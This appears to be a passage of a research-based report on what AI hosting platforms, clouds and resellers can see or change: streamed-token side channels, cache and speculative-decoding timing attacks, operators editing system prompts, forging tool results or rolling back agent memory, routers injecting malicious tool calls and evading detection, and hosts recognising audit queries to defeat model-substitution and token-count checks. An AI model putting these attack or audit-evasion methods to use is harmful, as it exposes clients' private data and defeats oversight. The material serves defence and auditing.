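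A critical post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage teams must cover any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. A developer whose models run on those companies' computers can protect its weights only about as well as they do. The dispute depends on who counts as an "insider", because the policy excluded insiders from the promise. If the word means only Anthropic's own staff, the promise covered a cloud provider's engineers. If it means anyone with access to the machines, the promise left out those engineers, who are the people outside Anthropic best placed to copy the weights.

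Both readings have some merit. In ordinary language, an Amazon engineer is not an Anthropic insider. But the definition depended on access rather than employment, and defending against people who run the machine is a different problem from defending against people who break into it. An engineer could also act alone, so whether a cloud company would ever authorise such a theft is a separate question.

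Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. Security roughly at RAND's SL4 appears only among the industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that the earlier policy presented some of these recommendations as unilateral commitments.

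The recommendations say that, for AI that can automate research, even malicious insiders with the highest access should not be able to cause a catastrophe. They mention employees and contractors, up to the chief executive, but don't make clear whether "other insiders" includes a cloud provider's staff. They also suggest that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers and also develop models, so such a regime could exempt the companies in the dispute.

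Anthropic's published summaries of versions 3.1 to 3.3 mention no change on this point. Anthropic has since issued version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026. A developer could settle the matter in one sentence by stating whether its security must withstand attacks by people who work for its cloud provider.

### What a streamed reply gives away

Encryption can keep content from an operator if it extends from the clinic into memory that the host cannot read. The operator then sees only metadata, but metadata can still be revealing, especially when the service streams its replies. A model produces one token at a time, and many services send each token immediately so the user can start reading.

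TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, hides the text but not its length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, express this as

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where C is a small constant. Suppose that a reply begins "The scan looks normal", that each word is one token, and that each token travels in its own message with 120 bytes of fixed overhead. Counting the spaces, the tokens are 3, 5, 6 and 7 characters long, so the messages are 123, 125, 126 and 127 bytes long. An observer who subtracts 120 from each has the token lengths.

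Many sentences fit the sequence of lengths 3, 5, 6, 7, but far fewer sensible passages fit a sequence of 200. In 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky trained a language model to suggest plausible sentences for a sequence of lengths. They reconstructed 27% of replies and inferred the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find unapproved AI agents on their computers.

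McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, tried the easier task of telling whether a conversation was about one chosen topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and put each to 28 models 100 times. They also asked 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. For every reply, they recorded the sizes of the encrypted messages and the time between them. They trained three kinds of classifier on these records and tested them on phrasings they had held back.

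Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that concern the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, and 71% for Amazon's Nova Lite, the most resistant model. Message sizes usually revealed more than timing did. For Mistral Large, a classifier using only sizes scored 100%, while one using only timing scored 64%.

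Almost half of the queries in this experiment concerned money laundering, which is not true of any real network. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated how the attack would perform with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected 100% precision if the attacker accepted catching only 5% to 20% of the target conversations.

That projection is less reliable than it sounds. For four of the models, the projected precision falls to 10.5% if the attacker tries to catch half of the targets. A single false alarm among about 2,300 ordinary test questions would produce this figure. At 10,000 ordinary conversations per target, that rate gives about 4.3 false alarms for every half a correct detection. The perfect scores therefore appear to mean that the classifier raised no false alarms in a sample of about 2,300, which is too small to show how it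 would perform on 10,000. McDonald and Bar Or also advise a conservative reading.

An operator watching one clinic has a much easier task than a government watching a whole network. For GPT-4o mini hosted by Microsoft, the projected precision is only 2.3% at 10% recall, which implies about one false alarm in 2,300 ordinary conversations. But if one in 20 of the clinic's requests concerned the topic, about 92% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. It would still miss nine out of ten relevant requests. The real precision might also be lower, because questions about heart disease resemble other medical questions more than questions about money laundering resemble randomly selected Quora questions.

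### Recognising models, tasks and agents

More recent research has moved from identifying single topics to identifying the kind of work a customer is doing. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models. Their classifier used packet sizes, directions and timing to identify the model with 97.7% accuracy (10% by chance) and the type of request, out of six, with 76.7% accuracy (17% by chance).

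They also gave teams of two to five agents ten kinds of task, including clinical reasoning and contract analysis. The classifier identified the task with up to 90.7% accuracy without seeing network addresses or the messages between agents. It could still detect tasks from one agent's traffic alone.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The classifier had been trained on labelled examples of every possible answer, only ten prompts represented each type of request, and all the agents used the same small model on the researchers' own server. Accuracy would probably be lower on real traffic, which includes work that fits none of the categories. Rewording the prompts made models harder to recognise but did not eliminate the leak.

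*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) introduced AgentPrint, which recognises an agent from the encrypted traffic between it and its user. *Detecting Shadow AI* gives AgentPrint's F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall with a maximum of 1, as 0.866. Pouryousef and colleagues add that AgentPrint can infer characteristics of users from the agents they use over time. For example, an operator who sees that someone often uses a fertility agent and a mortgage agent might infer that they may be trying to have a child and buy a home, without reading either conversation.

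All these studies assume an eavesdropper on the network, such as an internet provider or the owner of a Wi-Fi hotspot. *Detecting Shadow AI* notes that such an observer needs a place on the route to capture traffic and a separately trained classifier for each agent and provider, and has no means of linking the result to a particular user. A platform has fewer of these problems. The traffic already passes through its machines, and it knows which agents it hosts and whose account pays for them. If it charges by the token, it also has an exact token count, which an eavesdropper could only estimate. The published accuracies therefore probably understate what a platform could achieve under the same conditions.

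### Timing leaks from shared caches and faster generation

Some leaks come from methods that services use to save time and money. A prompt cache stores a model's work on a piece of text, so the next request containing the same text is cheaper and faster. If several customers share the cache, the speed of one customer's reply can depend on what another customer asked.

McDonald and Bar Or describe a timing attack by Zheng and colleagues. The attacker uses the same machine as the victim, sends guessed prompts and times the replies. An unusually fast reply suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning or, in caches that match by meaning, a similar prompt. To test whether another customer had sent a letter about a particular patient, an attacker would need to guess much of the wording. Guessing is easier for standard letters, which always begin the same way. McDonald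 and Bar Or inserted random spaces into their own questions so that cached answers would not distort their results.

On ordinary hosting, the operator runs the cache and can read its contents, so it doesn't need to guess them. The attack becomes useful when protected memory hides the cache. The operator can then open an account and send guesses like any other customer. This goes beyond watching, but it doesn't change anyone's request or break the service's rules.

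Speculative decoding leaks information through the timing of a reply. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together. If the draft is right, several tokens come out at once, but the reply slows down when the large model has to correct it. Predictable text therefore arrives faster than surprising text. Carlini and Nasr showed that someone on the network can measure these timing differences to tell prompts apart and, in some active attacks, to recover sensitive information.

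Even the total time taken to generate a reply can reveal sensitive information, because more tokens take longer to generate. Zhang and colleagues found that the number of tokens can depend on a sensitive property of the input, such as the language of a translation or the category that a model assigns. If the clinic's agent wrote one line about each routine referral and a paragraph about each urgent one, the platform's operator could tell them apart by timing the replies.

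### Where an agent's calls go

A chat has one destination, but an agent contacts many systems, and whoever delivers its tool calls has to know where to send them. Encrypting the contents of the calls does not hide their destinations. Suppose the clinic's agent queries the patient database, then contacts a cardiac centre, then a pharmacy. The platform can infer that a patient probably has a heart problem and a new prescription. It doesn't know who the patient is, but if it also hosts the clinic's appointment system, it may be able to work that out from the time of the calls.

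The operator can also see the order in which the system contacts each destination. A call to the approval system followed a minute later by a large transfer to the hospital suggests that a clinician approved the release of a record. A transfer without an earlier approval call suggests that the release needed no approval or that something went wrong. By counting such cases over several months, the operator could learn how strictly the clinic applies its approval rule.

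Pouryousef and colleagues got their results with all addresses hidden, so an observer who can see destinations has more information than their classifier had. They also mention PersonaFingerprint, which infers broad descriptions of users from the encrypted traffic an AI model produces as it browses the web. The clinic can reveal less about destinations by sending every external call through its own server. The platform would then see only one destination, but the clinic would have to run the server, and the sizes and timing of the traffic would remain visible.

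### Padding, batching and decoy messages

Services can make their traffic less informative in three main ways. Padding adds meaningless data so that a message's size no longer reveals the length of its text. Batching sends several tokens together. Packet injection mixes decoy messages with the real ones. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three on versions of GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was highly vulnerable and hard to protect.

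| Defence | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger, later pieces |
| Packet injection | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times the traffic |

Batches of at least five tokens removed most of the risk for most of the models tested, but the classifier still scored 99% on Alibaba's Qwen models, which already sent more than four tokens at a time. Packet injection reduced the classifier's score based on message sizes from 90% to 72% for xAI's Grok 3 mini, but made no useful difference for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

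McDonald and Bar Or think that random padding probably reduces the attack below the level of a practical risk with current methods. Their view is compatible with a score of 92.9%, because a score in that range can still mean very low precision when there are 10,000 ordinary conversations for every target. This reassurance applies to mass surveillance, but less so to an operator that already knows the customer is a clinic, where target conversations may be more common.

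McDonald and Bar Or warned providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text to streamed replies, as Cloudflare did after the attack by Weiss and colleagues. Some other providers declined to change anything, and some never answered. McDonald and Bar Or collected all their results before the fixes, so their scores describe the services of early and mid-2025.

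For stronger protection, a service can make every message the same size and send messages at a fixed rate, even when it has no data to send. This removes most of the pattern in the traffic but wastes bandwidth and delays replies. RAND's SL5 includes a related measure, constant inference time, to protect the weights. Few commercial services would accept fixed timing, because it makes every request take as long as a slow one.

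The clinic has a lower-overhead option, which is to turn off streaming. Its agent loses little if the whole reply arrives at once, because software cannot execute half a tool call. Turning off streaming removes the sequence of token lengths and the time gaps between tokens, but the operator can still see the reply's total size and the total time it took.

Padding can hide the size as well. Suppose that in a month the clinic sends 950 reminders of one kilobyte each and 50 records of 60 kilobytes each. Padding them all to 64 kilobytes increases the traffic 16-fold, from about 4 megabytes to 64 megabytes, which is still less than a few minutes of high-definition video. The time is harder to hide, because making a short request look slow means delaying the answer or giving the model extra work, and the platform might charge for the extra tokens. An itemised bill for each request would also reveal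 the length of the text, even if the clinic padded its messages.

### Separating the customer from the content

Padding hides what a message contains but not who sent it. Oblivious HTTP, an internet standard published in 2024, separates the sender's identity from the message's content by dividing the work between two operators. The user's software encrypts a request with a gateway's public key and sends it to a relay. The relay sees the user's network address but cannot read the request. It passes the request to the gateway, which can read it but sees only the relay's address. The reply returns the same way.

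This requires an extra network hop and some public-key encryption for each request, which add little to the seconds a language model may need to answer. The loss of streaming is more noticeable, because the basic standard encrypts a reply as a single message and the user has to wait for all of it. Sending the reply in encrypted pieces restores streaming but can again reveal the pattern of sizes and times.

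The separation holds only if the relay and gateway operators do not share information. The relay operator can still see when each user sends a request and how large it is, while the operator on the gateway side can see when each request arrives and what it contains. If one company runs both, or a court orders both operators to hand over their records, whoever holds both sets of records can match the requests by time and size. An observer who can see the traffic on both sides of the relay can attempt the same without either operator's cooperation.

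Oblivious HTTP would do little for the clinic, which needs to hide the content of its requests, because a relay mainly hides the sender. The prompts contain the clinic's name, the patient's name and the cardiology notes, and the gateway has to decrypt them before an ordinary model can use them. The clinic's agent also has to log in to a paid account, which identifies the clinic to the platform whatever address the request comes from. A member of the public who asks about chest pain without logging in would benefit much more from the relay, as long as the question doesn't include a name.

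## What an operator can change, and whether anyone outside would see it

An operator that changes something, unlike one that only copies it, gives other people a chance to notice.

On a managed platform, the operator writes and keeps the log, so the log cannot show whether the operator has tampered with the system. It is still useful for checking what other people did, such as when a receptionist denies having asked for a letter.

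A deviation leaves a trace only if someone the operator does not control holds something that would otherwise have been different. Suppose a hospital's mail server records that a patient's notes arrived at 10:14, and the clinic's own computers keep a copy of every approval. If the clinic has no approval for that patient, the two sets of records together form a trace, and the operator cannot remove it without breaking into the hospital or the clinic.

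A trace may be inconclusive, because the clinic's staff could have left the same two records by writing the rule wrongly. A trace also has no effect until someone compares the records, and few clinics routinely ask hospitals what they received.

### Points of interference

| Change | Effect at the clinic | Who could notice | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper or altered model | Worse or slanted letters | The clinic or an auditor | Many replies, and a trusted copy of the model for comparison |
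| Edited system prompt (the model's standing instructions) | The model follows instructions the clinic never wrote | The clinic or an auditor | The same comparison |
| Filter or gateway that is off, or always answers "allowed" | Notes leave without approval | An honest recipient | Its record of what arrived, and the clinic's own record of approvals |
| False tool result | The agent acts on wrong facts | Whoever runs the tool | A copy of the tool's real answer |
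| Deleted or rewritten log | Nobody can reconstruct events | Anyone with an earlier copy | That copy |
| Rollback or forking | The agent works from an old or private version of events | Anyone who remembers a later state or has seen another version | A note of the latest entry and its contents |
| Inflated token count | A larger bill | The clinic, for text it can see | Its own count |
| Refusal or delay | Late or missing letters | Everyone affected | The missing reply |

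The model is probably the most profitable thing to change. A host can load a smaller model, or a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits and needs less memory. Either will write fluent letters, so the swap is hard to detect from a single letter, and so is an edited system prompt. If the platform told the model to favour one private hospital in referrals, each referral might still look reasonable. Added instructions would increase the input token count, so the unexplained tokens that Wu and colleagues found at some relays could be a sign of an edited prompt, but the operator also reports that count.

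The clinic can test its gateway by inventing a patient and asking the agent to send that patient's notes without approval. A refusal shows that the gateway worked for that request at that moment. A platform that wanted to sell real notes would not need to disable the gateway, because it already has the notes. It would gain more by sending something in the clinic's name, such as a prescription request that a pharmacy will accept. The pharmacy keeps the request on file, so the clinic can ask the pharmacy for a record of it.

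A false tool result is easier to mistake for a model error. Suppose an agent writing a letter for a clinic looks up the patient's allergies in the clinic's database, and the platform changes "penicillin" to "none". The letter will contradict the database. A careful reader may find the error but will probably blame the model, because language models make such mistakes on their own.

An operator can also add tool calls to a model's reply. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* reports a study by Liu and colleagues of 428 commodity routers. Nine (about 2%) inserted malicious tool calls, 18 abused credentials that passed through them, and two adapted their behaviour to evade detection. A router that behaved well while the researchers were watching would not appear in these counts. The harm depends on what the agent's tools can reach, as Xie and colleagues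 note, and the clinic's agent can reach patient records and outgoing mail.

Rewriting an old log entry is riskier for the operator than writing a false one in the first place. If the clinic downloads the log every hour, it can use its copies to detect later changes, but not entries that were false from the start. Tamper-evident logs, which make later changes detectable, have the same limitation.

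Customers can easily see that a request was dropped, but it is hard to tell whether the operator dropped it deliberately. A platform that drops every request will soon lose the clinic as a customer, but dropping one referral in 500 looks like an ordinary network fault. Protected hardware offers little help against dropped requests. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that shields agents from a malicious cloud operator, but it excludes denial of service from the attacks the system resists.

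### Rollback and forking

An agent keeps state between requests, including approvals, earlier decisions and summaries of past work. Bodea and colleagues point out that agents consider past decisions when making new ones, so altering this memory can influence what they do next. Encryption with an integrity check exposes direct edits to the stored file, but it doesn't expose an operator replacing the file with an older version, because that version was genuine when the agent saved it.

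Rollback means restoring an old state as if it were current. Suppose a clinician approves the release of a record at 9:00 and cancels the approval at 9:20, after the patient objects. If the platform restores a copy from 9:10, the cancellation disappears and the approval is valid again, even though nobody has forged an entry.

Forking means showing different histories to different parties. The platform could show the clinic's manager a history that includes the cancellation while showing the gateway one that omits it. Each history is internally consistent, so neither looks suspicious when read alone.

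Someone can detect a rollback only if they know where the history should end. Bodea and colleagues' system numbers the entries in an agent's long-term memory with a trusted counter that only goes up. If the counter is at 5,212 and the platform presents a history that ends at entry 5,180, the history is out of date. The clinic could similarly record the latest entry number on its own computer.

Entry numbers alone may not reveal a fork, because both histories could contain 5,212 entries. In that case, people outside the platform could detect the fork only if both versions reached them and they compared the contents, or a hash of the contents, through a channel the platform does not control. Two branches of the clinic could do this by telephone. Checking the manager's history against the gateway's would not work, because the gateway belongs to the platform and can report whichever history the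 manager expects.

### Token counts that the customer cannot verify

The clinic can check its bill by counting the tokens in the text it sees, but the count may be ambiguous because the same text can be split in several ways. For example, "cardiology" might be one token or two. Many models also produce long reasoning before they answer. Providers charge for this reasoning but often show the customer only a summary, so the clinic may be unable to count the reasoning tokens.

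*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a statistical check by a trusted auditor with access to the model. The auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to encode each piece of text and compares that estimate with the counts the provider reports. In the experiments, about 70 queries were enough to flag a dishonest provider reliably.

A provider that knows how the check works can get past it. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) overstated usage by 50.85% across 1,000 requests without triggering the alarm, even though the auditor could read all the reasoning. They also defeated two audits designed for hidden reasoning. In one, the reported count rose by an average of 1,469%, which would turn an honest $100 bill into about $1,569. In the other, the provider supplied data used to train the auditor's software, and the software's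 estimate of the reasoning length rose by 247%.

These audits fail because they measure something related to the token count, not the count itself. One checks whether samples of the reasoning are relevant to the answer, but relevant text can come from somewhere other than the model's work on that request. The provider also controls the evidence and can often test a false report on a copy of the audit before submitting it. Hoque and colleagues tested only three audits, so others might work, and they do not claim that any commercial provider cheats in this way. Their results do show that passing such an audit is weak evidence of an honest bill. Better evidence would have to come from outside the provider's control, such as a third party that reruns the request or a cryptographic check of the computation.

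### Early tests of which model is answering

In black-box testing, the tester sends prompts and sees only the replies. Asking a model its name is not much use in such tests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, used a one-line system prompt to tell models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba that they were Meta's Llama, and the models then identified themselves much less accurately. Models also gave unreliable answers about their size and whether they were quantised.

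Outsiders can't detect a changed model by comparing individual replies, because models normally generate text partly at random. Cai and colleagues turned off that randomness for two small open models and compared hosted versions with copies on their own machines. Across 100 prompts, the outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in software and the behaviour of graphics chips.

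Testers therefore compare collections of replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gather one set from a trusted copy of the model and another from the service. They count the positions at which two replies have the same token. Call this count k, and let r and r′ be replies from the trusted copy and s and s′ replies from the service. With E for the average, the difference between the two sets is

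D = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(s, s′)] − 2E[k(r, s)]

If two replies agree in 12 positions on average, whether they come from the same set or different sets, D is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If replies from the same set still agree in 12 positions but replies from different sets agree in only nine, D is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To check whether a D of 6 could be due to chance, the tester can repeatedly shuffle all the replies into two new sets and count how often D is at least 6.

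Gao and colleagues tried this with 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, on models that had been quantised or given a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. The test's median power, the share of trials in which it detects a real difference, was 77.4%. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024, each offering one of four Llama models, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from the weights that Meta had released.

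Cai and colleagues examined how a host might avoid this kind of test. When the host used a quantised copy for only 20% of requests, the test caught it about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would flag an honest service. Software trained to recognise a model's writing style also failed. In earlier research it had distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy, but its accuracy at telling a model from its quantised copy was close to 50%, or about chance.

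Some of these failures matter less than they seem. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on a broad knowledge benchmark and its quantised copy scored 77.84%, so a customer who received the copy would lose little on that kind of work. A model altered to behave differently on one subject, such as cardiology referrals, is more worrying because its replies to general test prompts could still match the original's.

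### What testers found at resellers

A reseller can charge for an expensive model, supply a cheap one and keep the difference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell leading models through undisclosed routes, including in countries where the developers do not offer them. It identified 17 such services, used in 187 research papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services.

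The researchers tested eight models at each of three services, using a fingerprinting tool that compares replies with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed this test. At two of the three services, the supposed GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model.

To measure the tool's errors, the researchers built six endpoints, three that served the advertised model and three that substituted another. The tool wrongly flagged 3% of the trials without a substitution and missed 5% of the substitutions. At that rate, false alarms would explain only about one of the 11 failures in 24 tests. But a mismatch does not prove fraud. In four of the 11 failures, the closest match was a newer or larger model than the one on sale, so cost-cutting is an unlikely explanation for those four.

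Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on questions from a US medical licensing benchmark through Google's own service, but about 37% through each of the three resellers. The fingerprinting tool still identified it as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three, although the match was loose at one. A clinic that tested only the model's identity could therefore have approved a service that got most of the benchmark questions wrong. The researchers could not tell from the scores why the resellers' results were lower.

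### Newer tests and their false alarms

Three tests published in 2026 use short questions that models answer in distinctive patterns. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) look for facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. Most models agree about famous facts, and a single model may contradict itself about very obscure ones. For some questions between these extremes, one model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, while other models often answer differently.

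In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask for random numbers and strings, because each model has its own biases when generating random output. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask models to choose from short lists of items such as numbers, letters or colours. They ask a service five questions, 50 times each, and compare the answers with 5,000 stored answers from a trusted source.

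Each of Miao and colleagues' questions yields a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Some questions may not distinguish a particular pair of models, so averaging the p-values could hide strong evidence from a question that does. The test instead averages tan[π(½ − p)] across the questions. If four p-values are 0.5 and the fifth is 0.0001, the first four contribute zero and the fifth about 3,183. The average is about 637, which converts back to a combined p-value of 0.0005. Averaging the p-values directly would have given 0.4, which would not suggest a difference.

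| Test | When the service always substitutes | When it sometimes substitutes | False alarms in its developers' trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Detected all 155 pairs in which the substitute was cheaper or in the same price tier | 95% detection once the substitute handles 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the pair | 0 of 16 |
| Zhang, Zhang and Qin | Ranked a substitute as more suspicious than the real model 99% of the time, within one model family | 85% average detection at 30% of requests, for pairs that differ enough | 1.7% |
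| Miao and colleagues | Over 99.5% correct decisions for each of four models examined closely, honest cases included | Share of substituted requests estimated in simulations only | Target rate of 5% |

The tests are also cheap. Miao and colleagues put the cost of an audit at $0.003 to $0.048 for four models, and Fang and colleagues paid about $0.67 to audit GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model they tested. Both figures exclude the cost of the initial collection of reference answers.

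The low false-alarm rates depend on the service using much the same settings as the reference. Fang and colleagues tested five models under six combinations of role instructions and other settings, for a total of 30 trials with genuine models. The test by Gao and colleagues wrongly flagged 29 of them, the random-number test flagged six, and Fang and colleagues' own test flagged none. They had designed their test to tolerate such variation, so the comparison favours it, but other researchers have found the same weakness. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared providers offering the same model and found a detectable difference in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute the differences to quantisation and low-level software.

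An alarm therefore means that a service differs from the reference, which may have an innocent explanation, but the pattern of alarms can be more informative. Fang and colleagues flagged seven of 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms, and six of the seven were selling Claude models. They also tested seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. The cheaper version failed on five platforms and the more expensive one on only one. Innocent software differences could still be responsible, but cost-cutting is a likelier explanation when the cheaper version fails so much more often. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) describes another audit tool, GateScope, which examines conversations, billing and delays as well as individual replies, using only what an ordinary customer can see. Zhang, Zhang and Qin report that it recorded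 silent downgrades, switched models and billing deviations at live gateways.

An audit that is sensitive to a model's settings can help a customer detect an edited system prompt, but not reliably. When Miao and colleagues made minor changes to the settings of Claude Sonnet 5.5, such as adding a neutral system prompt, at least 69% of audits raised no alarm. An audit that asks a model to choose between colours might also miss a hidden instruction about cardiac referrals, because the instruction might not affect those choices.

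### How many requests to check

A customer can also check individual requests, which suits the clinic's approval rule because each letter either had an approval or did not. Suppose that the platform alters a fraction p of requests and the clinic checks n of them, chosen at random, without ever making a mistake. Each check misses the tampering with probability 1 − p, so all n checks miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of detection is

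1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1% and n is 300, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of detection requires about 3/p checks. If one request in 1,000 is altered, the clinic would need about 3,000 checks, and 300 would give it only a 26% chance of detection.

Rare alterations are much harder to find. If the clinic makes 20,000 requests a year and the platform alters one, 300 random checks have a 1.5% chance of including it. Deterring an operator that stands to gain $1 million, or lose $50 million if caught, requires a chance of about 2%, or roughly 400 checks. To deter an intruder, the clinic might have to check nearly every request.

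Real checks miss some altered requests and flag some untouched ones. If a check recognises only half of the altered requests, the clinic has to replace p with p/2 in the formula. If 1% of untouched requests fail the check, 300 checks will produce about three false alarms alongside three correct alarms, and the clinic will not know which are which.

The formula also holds only if the operator cannot tell which requests are tests. If the operator recognises a fraction r of the tests and behaves properly during them, p falls to p(1 − r). With p at 1% and 300 tests, recognising 90% of them cuts the chance of detection from 95% to 26%. If the operator recognises all of them, the chance is zero, however many tests the clinic runs.

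An operator could realistically recognise test questions. For example, a clinic that normally sends cardiology letters would stand out if it suddenly asked for 250 choices from short lists. Cai and colleagues describe how a host could identify known benchmark questions, send them to the genuine model and use a cheaper one for everything else. Fang and colleagues make their questions look ordinary and replace them regularly, but their method offers no security against an operator that recognises every question. Miao and colleagues leave the problem for future work.

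The clinic can avoid this problem by checking real requests after the platform has handled them. It could draw 300 of last month's letters at random from the hospitals' records and look for each approval in its own files. The platform would have had to decide whether to tamper before anyone knew which letters the clinic would check. Asharov and Orlandi's protocol relies on the same order of events. This works less well for checking the model, because a trusted copy of the model would probably word the same letter differently even if the platform had been honest.

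## Contracts, access records, audits and planted secrets

The clinic can find an unapproved letter in the records of the hospital that received it. If an employee of the platform only reads a patient's notes, no outside record changes. Customers worried about such reading therefore usually rely on a contract, the operator's records of staff access, an auditor's report or the operator's account of how it built its machines. All of these depend on the operator keeping its word. A planted secret can expose a reader without the operator's help, and a large 2026 study that used planted secrets found several operators whose promises had failed.

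### What a zero data retention promise covers

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider promises not to store prompts and replies after it has served a request. This promise requires more than honest-but-curious behaviour, because Goldreich's semi-honest party keeps a record of everything it receives.

If the provider keeps the promise, it holds much less data that an intruder or employee could later copy or a court could order it to hand over. Suppose the clinic sends 20,000 requests a year and an intruder spends one hour inside the provider's systems. If the provider stores prompts for 30 days, the intruder can copy about 1,640 of the clinic's requests. Under ZDR, the intruder can copy only the requests that pass through during that hour, about two. An intruder who stays for months gets everything sent in that time, with or without ZDR.

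Zero data retention (ZDR) can have exceptions. OpenRouter, a large router, defines it as no storage after processing except on essential safety paths, according to the Korean journalist 송 (2026) in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*. Customers can also pick the wrong setting. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that turning off training on OpenRouter excludes providers that train on prompts but not providers that keep them. A separate setting excludes providers that may store data, but OpenRouter allows them by default.

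A zero-data-retention (ZDR) flag binds only the company that receives the request. If that company forwards the request, the clinic has no contract with the next company, whose terms may be looser. *What you're actually connecting to when you deploy OpenClaw* (dstreefkerk, 2026) reports that under the terms of the Chinese AI developer MiniMax, using or disclosing confidential information to improve its algorithms or services is not a breach of confidentiality.

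The contract gives the clinic a legal claim if the clinic can show that the provider stored a prompt, but the contract provides no evidence of storage.

### Staff approvals and access records

Google's Access Approval and Microsoft's Customer Lockbox require support engineers to get a customer's approval before opening the customer's data to fix a fault. Google's Access Transparency also gives the customer a log of what staff opened, when, and the reason they gave.

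These controls help against one careless or dishonest employee, who would have to get past software that other people run. They do little against the company as a whole, because it writes both the software and the log. An entry in the log is good evidence that someone looked, but someone could also look without the operator's software recording it. Both companies also make exceptions, including for some emergencies and legal demands. Automated processing doesn't need the clinic's approval either, so a filter that reads every prompt will never appear in the approval queue.

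Google also lets customers keep the key to their stored data with an outside key manager. Google then has to request the key and give a reason, and the key manager keeps its own log of the requests. That log is a trace, because Google can't edit it. But Google writes the reasons, and the clinic has no control over the plaintext once Google's software has decrypted the data.

### What auditors examine

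Many AI hosts offer customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm examines the host's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The host describes its own system and chooses which criteria to include beyond the mandatory security criteria. For a Type 1 report, the firm assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, it also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year.

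Auditors normally test samples. If 10 of 1,000 staff accesses lacked the required approval and the auditor checks 25 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 10 is about 22%. The auditor also draws the sample from records that the operator supplies, so an access that left no record can't be in it. A SOC 2 report may also exclude the company's suppliers, so a router's report may not cover the hosts that run the models.

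Audits are better at finding careless companies than dishonest ones, and even a company that passes can make a serious mistake soon afterwards. The model host Together AI was certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, on 10 June 2026, according to the timeline in PulseAugur's *Together AI*. Customer prompts that later leaked from Together date mainly from 24 June to 14 July. The certificate may still have been correct, because it covers how a company manages risk and doesn't guarantee that nobody will publish a password.

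### Machines without a staff login

AWS tries to remove staff access with Nitro, the design behind its current virtual machines. Nitro moves storage, networking and management onto separate hardware cards and leaves a minimal hypervisor on the main processor. AWS says that its staff cannot log in to these machines and that none of the remaining administrative commands can read a customer's memory. Its service terms also include a commitment about staff access.

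The security company NCC Group reviewed the Nitro design at AWS's request and reported in 2023 that it had found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims. A reviewed design is better evidence than a rule telling staff not to look, because an employee can break a rule alone, while adding a login to Nitro would require changing software that AWS tests and signs.

AWS itself could still make that change, by choice or under a legal order, since it writes, signs and installs the software. The clinic also can't learn from a design review what is running on a particular machine today. Nitro protects virtual machines from the staff who run the hosts, but on a managed service such as Bedrock, AWS's own software receives the prompt in plaintext.

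| Control | What it shows | Who produces the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ZDR contract | What the provider promised | The provider |
| Staff approval and access log | The accesses that the operator's software recorded | The operator |
| Outside key manager | Each time the operator requested the key | The customer or its supplier |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | That sampled controls worked during a past period | An auditor, from the operator's records |
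| Nitro and its review | That the design gave staff no way in when the reviewers examined it | AWS, and a reviewer it hired |

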